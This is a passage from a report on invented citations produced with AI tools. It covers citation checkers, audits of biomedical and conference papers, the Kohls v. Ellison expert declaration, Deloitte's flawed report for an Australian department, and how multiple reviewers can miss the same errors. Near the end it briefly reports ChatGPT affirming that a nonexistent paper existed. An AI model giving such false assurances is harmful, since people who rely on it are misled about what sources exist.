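These percentages may not apply to checking a brief, which is harder than choosing a holding from a list. None of these studies tested the most capable models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

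### Commercial products and courts

Most public information about the accuracy of commercial citation checkers comes from the companies that sell them. *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Filevine's chief executive considers its citator and brief checker at least as good as the leading citators. According to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025), Clearbrief says that it can verify Westlaw numbers by matching them to cases in other databases. If this works as described, it would prevent many of the false alarms in the Princeton test. BriefCatch RealityCheck combines a database lookup with AI analysis of quotations and holdings, according to an ABA Journal overview.

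Searches found no independent measurements of these products' recall or precision. A court or law firm could test them before buying, and Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use LePhantomCite for this. The benchmark would not show whether a product detects decisions that a later court has set aside. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on such decisions when writing briefs.

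Little is known about how often courts run checkers on filings. In a Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their work, but that figure includes uses other than checking citations. The Los Angeles County Superior Court has announced a pilot of an AI tool that the start-up Learned Hand makes for judges. Judge Neals's office had checking software but did not run it on the *CorMedix* draft.

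The Princeton CITP researchers' summary of their results, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, says that checking agents are improving but are not yet accurate enough for courts, which can tolerate little error. The Tenth Circuit has adopted a rule that requires human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

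Walter (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could*, proposes that filers submit copies of the cases they cite and that courts check them automatically on arrival. The checker would then have full texts, possibly with page numbers, but it would still have to look up each case elsewhere because the copies could be fake.

Suppose a court received 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and 1 percent of the citations were false. At the rates estimated for Claude Code, the checker would catch about 126 of the 200 false citations and raise nearly 1,300 false alarms. If the court rejected every flagged brief, it would turn away many honest filers. It could instead send the flags to the filers and give them a day to correct or confirm each citation, so that the person who cited the case would have to look it up.

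## What carries over to science, medicine, consulting and government

Four features of litigation help courts catch false citations. Published decisions have unique citations, so a reader can look them up. The other side gains by finding an error. A named lawyer signs each filing, and a judge can fine that lawyer for what it contains. Judges publish orders about the errors they find, so other lawyers learn what to look for. Courts still miss false citations, and court cases alone can't show how much each feature contributes. Other professions have some of these features and lack others, so their failures give a rough idea of which features matter.

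### A reference that 398 papers cited

Science arguably has a better register than the law does. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent number that leads to the article's web page, and anyone can search for titles for free, though these tools help only if someone uses them.

Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor at Leiden University, noticed a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. He once had a colleague named Van de Geer, so he tried to find the article. It did not exist, and neither did the *Journal of Science Communications*, which had supposedly published it in volume 163. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs.

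In October 2017, a search of the Web of Science, a commercial index of research papers, found 398 papers that cited a nonexistent article. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) attributes most of these citations to a template that conference organizers gave authors. The template ended with the article as a sample reference, and some authors didn't delete it. Nearly 90 percent of the 398 were conference papers, many of them in Elsevier's Procedia series. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers had the mistake.

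That doesn't explain everything. Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor, opened 12 of the most cited papers and found that eight cited the phantom article to support a statement on an unrelated subject. About 40 of the 398 papers were in established journals. Harzing suspects that numbered references hid the problem, since readers see only a number in the text, not the title. She also suspects that a software bug may have contributed. Several authors told Retraction Watch, for its article *The "phantom reference"*, that the citation was a mistake, and one got the publisher to agree to a correction.

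All of this happened before ChatGPT. A title search would have exposed the reference in a minute, but editors and reviewers had little to gain from running one.

### Invented references in 2025 and 2026

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 cited a work that did not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

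In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references in four collections of papers, including a sample from PubMed Central. The share with no match was steady until late 2022 and then rose. They attributed the increase to language models and estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

These results differ more than they appear to. Zhao and colleagues put the rate of invented references in PubMed Central at 0.27 percent in August 2025. Papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so that is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found about 57 per 10,000 in early 2026, according to *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), an interview with Topaz.

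Topaz's figure is probably too low. According to Practical Neurology, the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, and many invented references may have none. The team also estimated how many of the references it flagged were fake, but not how many fakes it missed. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high because it includes any other kind of unfindable reference that became more common after 2022, though they consider it conservative. The number is uncertain by a factor of about twenty, but both methods show a steep rise.

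Counts at individual conferences also rose. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

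Audits can badly overcount missing citations, though. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be found. In November, İlter corrected this to 0.14 percent, or 13 of 9,012 references, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The original program had garbled many references when reading them from PDF files. None of the supposedly missing references that İlter could trace had been invented.

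### Reviewers and authors in science

Scientific papers pass through several hands before publication, but few of those people have a reason to look for fakes. Zhao and colleagues examined moderation at arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. The papers that moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of the papers they accepted, but 78.8 percent of the invented references still got through. The researchers also followed 2,241 papers from bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, to their published versions. Journals published 85.3 percent of the invented references unchanged. (Multiplying the two percentages would be a mistake, because they describe different sites.)

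Tay points out that peer reviewers mostly judge a paper's methods and argument. They lose nothing if a reference is false, whereas an opposing lawyer can lose the case over a false precedent. An attentive reader can still catch a fake. Topaz began the audit after a journal editor questioned a reference in a commentary that Topaz had polished with a chatbot. The chatbot had added a fake reference, and Topaz had missed it despite checking them all.

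Scientists also sign their work, and some have faced consequences for errors in it. In July 2026, *PNAS*, a leading American journal, retracted a commentary on the aging brain about nine months after publishing it. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the commentary's writers had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed ID numbers into formatted references, and that most of the resulting references could not be found. It also reports that a Hong Kong professor gave up an associate deanship over a paper with invented references.

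Such penalties are rare. When Topaz's team did its audit, 98.4 percent of the papers with invented references had been neither corrected nor retracted. Some of these papers were recent, and journals can take months to act, so the share will probably fall. But if only about one affected paper in sixty has any consequence for its authors, even a severe penalty gives them little reason to check their references.

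### *Kohls v. Ellison*

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, scientific references were read by someone who wanted to discredit them. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged a Minnesota law that banned certain deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) intended to hurt a political candidate or influence an election. To defend the law, the state's attorney general submitted a sworn declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor and an expert on AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two nonexistent articles and listed the wrong authors for a third.

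A *Volokh Conspiracy* post by HLLI, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs, describes how its lawyers checked one of the articles. The DOI led to an error page. The journal was real, but the cited pages belonged to other articles. The lawyers then searched Google and Bing for the title and Google Scholar for the supposed author's work, and found nothing. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who had studied forged takedown orders, found the second fake.

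Hancock admitted that GPT-4o had produced the references. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion* of January 10, 2025, notes that he normally uses software to check references in his academic articles but had not done so here. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent, but she excluded the declaration and did not let the state submit a corrected version.

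The plaintiffs had also attacked a second expert, Jevin West, for vague reasoning and for contradicting his own book. Provinzino rejected those arguments and kept West's declaration. The plaintiffs therefore gained more from finding fake references than from criticizing the experts' reasoning, which gives opponents a strong incentive to look for fakes. But the case is well known because the plaintiffs succeeded, so it doesn't show how often opponents catch false references in expert evidence.

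### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. On July 1, 2025, three days before the date of the final report, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems. Emails DEWR later released show that nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers.

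The report also cited, in six footnotes, a nonexistent book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. The official's list does not mention it. The citations had no link, so someone testing only links would have missed them.

An academic who studies welfare alerted the *Australian Financial Review*. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* credits Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney with identifying the errors. Crawford confirmed that the book did not exist. When the newspaper asked about it on August 22, Deloitte told DEWR that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist revealed that the report also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. The case number given for the order belonged to an unrelated migration case.

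In a September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte said its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format citations. Staff had reviewed the output but corrected only some of the errors.

Deloitte's first corrections cited real sources, but those sources probably don't support the claims they were cited for. Deloitte replaced six invented citations to particular pages of Crawford's book with citations to a single real chapter that Crawford had co-written, and gave no page numbers. It replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams about social security with a real one by Adams about the office of Australia's information commissioner. The immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* tried a similar substitution.

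DEWR's documents also include a spreadsheet that marks each reference as accurate or in need of review. It caught many errors but also shows the limits of a quick lookup. Two footnotes cite the same title by Rik van Berkel, one as a book chapter and the other as a journal article, and the spreadsheet marks both as accurate. It also marks interview records as accurate while noting that they are "held on file and not publicly available."

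Deloitte, which signed the report, did refund part of its fee. In a letter of September 8, among the documents DEWR released, the department demanded that Deloitte return the last payment of A$97,587. The refund was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 fee, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte delivered a corrected report on September 26, after a review under its chief risk officer. DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records another round of corrections in February 2026.

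### Who reads a report critically?

A client who commissions a report usually wants to use it, so critical readers often come from elsewhere. Sometimes they are the people or organizations that the report describes. KPMG, another consulting firm, withdrew a report on AI in June 2026 after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said its claims about their use of AI were untrue, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. No register lists which companies use which AI tools, but each organization could check the claim about itself. Invented studies are harder to catch this way because the supposed author may never see the report. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Deloitte cited fake studies under real researchers' names in a report on health staffing for a Canadian province.

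When someone sues a government, the opposing side has a reason to look for faults in its evidence. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent citations. These citations appeared where the law required the department to have evidence. An official report that nobody challenges in court may never be checked this way.

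### Medical research and patients' records

A false reference in medical research can affect treatment, because doctors rely on review articles and the guidelines based on them. Topaz told the interviewer that reviews had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. In the most extreme example, a 2025 paper on a specialized kind of surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fake and named real experts in the field as authors.

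Chatbots also invent references when they give medical advice. Zhao and colleagues cite five experiments from 2023 to 2025, four of them on medical or mental health topics, in which language models invented between 19.9 and 91.4 percent of the references they gave. A patient or doctor could at least check whether those references exist.

Patients' records are harder to check. Suppose an AI tool that drafts notes from consultations writes that a patient stopped taking a blood thinner in March. No public index lists what patients have told their doctors, so someone checking the sentence would need a recording, the pharmacy's records or the patient. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about claims in clinical notes, and expect errors there to be more common and harder to detect than in science.

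Of the four features that help courts, only the named signer is clearly present in medical notes, which a doctor normally signs. The patient has a strong interest in the note's accuracy but may never read it. Confidentiality also makes failures hard to publish. The audits of references don't cover patients' records, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur or how many of them doctors catch.

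### Why another reviewer may not help

An organization that discovers a false reference will often add a reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the new reviewer catches errors that the others miss.

Suppose three reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, 2.7 percent of errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 30 percent get through, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed.

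| Which errors the reviewers miss | Share that all three miss |
| --- | --- |
| Each misses a different 30% | 0% |
| Misses are independent | 2.7% |
| Everyone catches the easy half; each independently catches 40% of the hard half | 10.8% |
| All miss the same 30% | 30% |

The third row is probably closer to real life than the second, because some errors are harder to spot than others. If each of three reviewers working separately has a chance *m* of missing a particular error, the chance that all three miss it is *m*³. When *m* varies from error to error, the average of *m*³ is greater than the cube of the average *m*, so multiplying the reviewers' average miss rates makes the process look safer than it is.

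Automated checks can also miss the same errors. Nine of the 13 fakes that İlter found combined details of real works with invented authors or altered titles. Two of these had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so someone who followed the number would have found a real paper on the right subject. A search for a similar title could have led to the same paper. İlter's automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a nonexistent paper, it said the paper existed and pointed to a web page that had cited it. A second checker that searched the web could make the same mistake.

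Reviewers may also become less careful when they know that others will check. In *Torres Campos*, each person in the chain relied on someone else to look up the cases. If three reviewers become so lax that each catches only 33 percent of errors, together they miss about 30 percent, the same as one careful reviewer working alone.

More checks also mean more false alarms. Claude Code wrongly flags an estimated 6.4 percent of genuine citations. If three automated checkers each had that error rate and made their errors independently, together they would wrongly flag about 18 percent.

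### Better ways to check

The first row of the table suggests having one reviewer check that a source exists and another check that it supports the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) describes CiteTracer, a system for checking scientific references that separates the same two tasks. Reviewers should also record the two results separately, so that nobody takes "exists" to mean "supports". Separating the checks works less well when people disagree about what a source means. The Deloitte report used an article by Terry Carney to support a recommendation, and the journalist objected that the article argued against some of the ideas behind it. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature." A second reader can point out such a dispute but may not be able to settle it.

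Whoever checks a reference should open the source itself, not another document that cites it. Citations don't prove that a source exists, and Van der Geer had 398 of them. For unpublished evidence, the source may be an interview transcript, a data file or a recording. Software can make some of these checks unnecessary. Tay describes a design in which the language model writes only the ID number of a document it has retrieved, and ordinary code replaces the number with the full reference from a database. The ID numbers for the *PNAS* commentary's references were already available, so a simple lookup could have produced them without a language model. Tay's design prevents invented references, but the model can still misdescribe a real document. It also needs a database, which a doctor checking a note of an unrecorded conversation doesn't have.

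Organizations should also record who checked each reference, which source they opened and what they found. Later reviewers could then see what nobody had checked, instead of assuming that someone had. DEWR's spreadsheet comes close. It lists a finding and often a link for each reference, but it has no column for the checker's name or for whether anyone read the source. It isn't clear that such a record would make checkers more careful, since Hancock signed his declaration under penalty of perjury and still didn't look up the references.

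None of the cases here tests these practices directly. The audits by Topaz's team and by Zhao and colleagues counted errors in papers but did not compare journals that open the cited works with journals that don't. A journal could test the practices by randomly assigning accepted papers to its usual editing or to a separate check that each cited work exists and supports the claim, and having someone else examine the references in both groups. A hospital could run a similar test on consultations that patients agree to have recorded. Everyone knows the consultation took place, so the check would consist almost entirely of comparing the note with what the patient said.
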